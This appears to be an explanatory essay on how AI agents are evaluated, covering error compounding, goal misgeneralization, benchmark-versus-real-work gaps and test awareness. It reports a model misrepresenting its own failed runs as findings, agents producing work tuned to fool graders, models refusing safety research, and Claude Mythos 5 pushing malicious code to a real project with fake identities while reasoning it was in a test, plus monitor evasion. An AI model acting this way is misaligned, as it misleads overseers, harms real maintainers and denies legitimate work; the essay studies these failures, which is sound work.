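Real agents depart from the formula, mostly because they can correct themselves. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 37% of its 100-step tasks if it repairs no mistakes, and 90% if it repairs nine out of ten. Mistakes also cluster in certain tasks. If the 1% error rate comes entirely from one task in ten, where the agent gets 10% of the steps wrong, it completes about 90% of all tasks without repairing anything.

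A mistake can also make later ones more likely, because it may lead the agent into a situation that its training didn't cover. The agent then causes its own distribution shift. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, an agent makes one mistake on average if its mistakes don't affect later steps. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average is 37.

Agents can complete long tasks by correcting their own mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and installer. If each step were 99% accurate and errors were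 independent, the chance of getting even 10,000 steps right in a row would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agents must have found and fixed many mistakes.

Long runs can also produce a lot of code but nothing of value, as the software developer Armin Ronacher found when he let OpenAI's Astra model work for 35 hours, using around 4 billion tokens. He suspects that training rewards the model for finishing long tasks and hardly penalizes bad code. These are only two anecdotes, one of them from the model's developer. But it may matter that builders can easily tell when an operating system fails to boot, whereas poorly organized code can run without any error message.

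Repeated runs measure reliability better than single runs. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task passes three runs in a row on only 51% of tasks, while one that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks passes all three runs on that 80%. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, which tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. Each task is run three times under identical conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

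### Running past the coin

Whether an agent has learned the intended goal is easiest to study in simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified.

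Counting coins alone would have made the failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.5%. The 3.6-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

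Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

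To separate wrong aims from lost skill, they propose a formal test. It compares two explanations of a recorded episode τ, one in which the agent pursues some reward R and one in which it follows an arbitrary program d:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

η is the weight given in advance to each reward or program. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is larger on average. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. When the agent got stuck after its starting point changed, its path was more than ten times as probable under the second. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on observing the agent's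 behavior.

Moving the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more variation helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

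One objection is that the agent made no error, because its training never determined the goal. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward when the coin is always at the end, so only the researchers' intentions make one of them right. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They describe CoinRun as a case of underspecification, like the identically trained image networks that failed in different ways, and the running agent had in effect found a shortcut. The objection is weaker for the mazes, where the agent kept heading for the corner even though the cheese was no longer always there. It is also little help to developers, because they can vary the coin's position only if they have realized that it might change.

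Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that pursues the wrong aim may be more dangerous than one that loses its skill, since a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one. They distinguish pursuing the wrong aim from having a badly chosen reward. The CoinRun agent would have scored poorly on the new levels by its own training reward. By contrast, a coding agent that writes sloppy code because its reward only counts passed tests scores well, and the fault lies in the reward.

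### Passing the tests and doing the job

Automated tests are the usual way to score coding agents. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with leaked solutions and faulty tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

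The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Some rejected changes were badly written or broke other code, and others didn't fix the original problem.

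The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers normally do, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the rejection rate doesn't apply to the models of late 2026, but passing a test and having a change accepted are still different measurements.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have returned the work on every one of those tasks for revision if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit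 so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

A model that scores 65% can still fail to finish most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it does so 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but a user who needs all of them met will still see a success rate far below the average score. The score also leaves out some progress, because the researchers had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

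The next round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included two models that roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but tied with it on the work tasks. The October set had only 11 tasks, so the averages are rough, but the index was a poor guide to which of these models did Epoch's work better.

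Private versions of public benchmarks show similar discrepancies. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, extended a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations and kept the new version private. The table shows its results for five models.

| Model | Public version | Private version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
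| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All the scores may have fallen because the new tasks are harder. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last of the five to first. Training on material close to the public tasks could have changed the ranking, and so could a different mix of tasks. On the rebuilt image tests, by contrast, the ranking hardly changed.

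In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies the same criticism to forecasts. METR estimates the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human, and others extrapolate the trend. Naam compares these extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's internal figure for an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is loose because employees choose which tasks to give agents, and these may differ greatly from the benchmark's tasks. Still, it suggests that agents do better on tasks with a clear pass or fail than on typical real work.

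Automated graders can miss the same failures that automated tests miss. The Center for AI Safety runs an index that scores agents on freelance projects by whether a client would accept the work. The best score rose from 2.5% at launch to 16.1% by mid-2026. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A grader who looked only at the picture could easily have approved the work. The center tried an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

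Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's finding of a high index score alongside weaker work.

### Progress on unfamiliar tasks

Agents can do more than repeat what they have practiced. Models have solved open mathematical problems, and they can also handle practical tasks that come with no ready-made instructions. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which the author knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and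 wrote six playable games on the first try. The article also reports areas where the model fell well behind human experts, and calls this unevenness "jagged".

Language models' skill can vary widely between tasks in the same test. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports on nine models that wrote code to control a virtual humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and then faced new room layouts and lighting. All nine earned full marks for steering through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 57.5.

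In the laundry room, these models had the right aim but lacked the skill. The software around a model may account for some of that gap. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Software can also change rankings. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another, so a score measures the model and its tools together.

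### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Tests of conduct, which check whether a model lies, cheats or exceeds its permissions, face a problem that a sepsis model never poses. The model may recognize the test and behave differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. If it recognizes a share a of the test cases, the measured rate is

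$$a\cdot 1\% + (1-a)\cdot 10\%$$

If the model recognizes 80% of test cases as tests, the measured misconduct rate is 2.8%. The true rate in deployment is about 9.6% if the model mistakes only 5% of real cases for tests. If the next version recognizes 95% of test cases, the measured rate drops to about 1.5% even though its conduct in real cases hasn't improved.

A dispute of this kind followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, the institute was testing models' hacking skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Kumari explains in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code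 to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Two results suggest that the model could still harm real people in deployment. When the researchers edited its summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, as The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm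 real people.

The stated belief that the target was simulated may therefore have been more a justification for the attack than its cause. The people in the original incident were real, and a model that mistakes real life for a test can do real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

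Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training would lower the attack rate, but so would greater awareness of being tested, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports more signs that the model recognized evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the same result from one that rarely notices a test. The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

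### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize by basing them on real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models act as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. When a model refuses, the test doesn't show whether it would have sabotaged the work had it accepted.

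ShellBench is based on more than 10 million anonymized interactions between people and agents. Its tasks include everyday problems such as outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News reports that agents violated at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. About 10% of the attempts that got the right result also violated one, so a test that checked only the result would have passed them. Realistic tasks should make the test more like deployment, but neither ShellBench nor the sabotage study compares its results with what the same agents later did in use.

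Replaying a recorded session comes closest to such a check, because the outcome is already known. According to Kumari, Anthropic restarted the July session from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of the replays. For three other models, the rate was between 0% and 13%. Most of the Mythos 5 replays therefore reproduced what it had done, but they don't show how often an agent would reach that point. If one session in 1,000 did, an 83% rate would mean fewer than one attack per 1,000 sessions.

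They also work backward, starting from a known failure and reproducing it. A forward test would replay a sample of ordinary conversations with a new model before its release, then compare the predicted rate of misconduct with the model's actual rate in use after release. Recordings suit this purpose best when the model only has to write the next reply. If an agent takes a different action from the recorded one, the evaluators have to simulate the response, and a clumsy simulation reveals that the situation is a test.

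Even a perfectly realistic replay can miss rare failures. If a model makes no serious mistake in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 conversations, that limit is 0.03%, so a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 300 serious failures daily, if its users keep asking for the same kinds of things.
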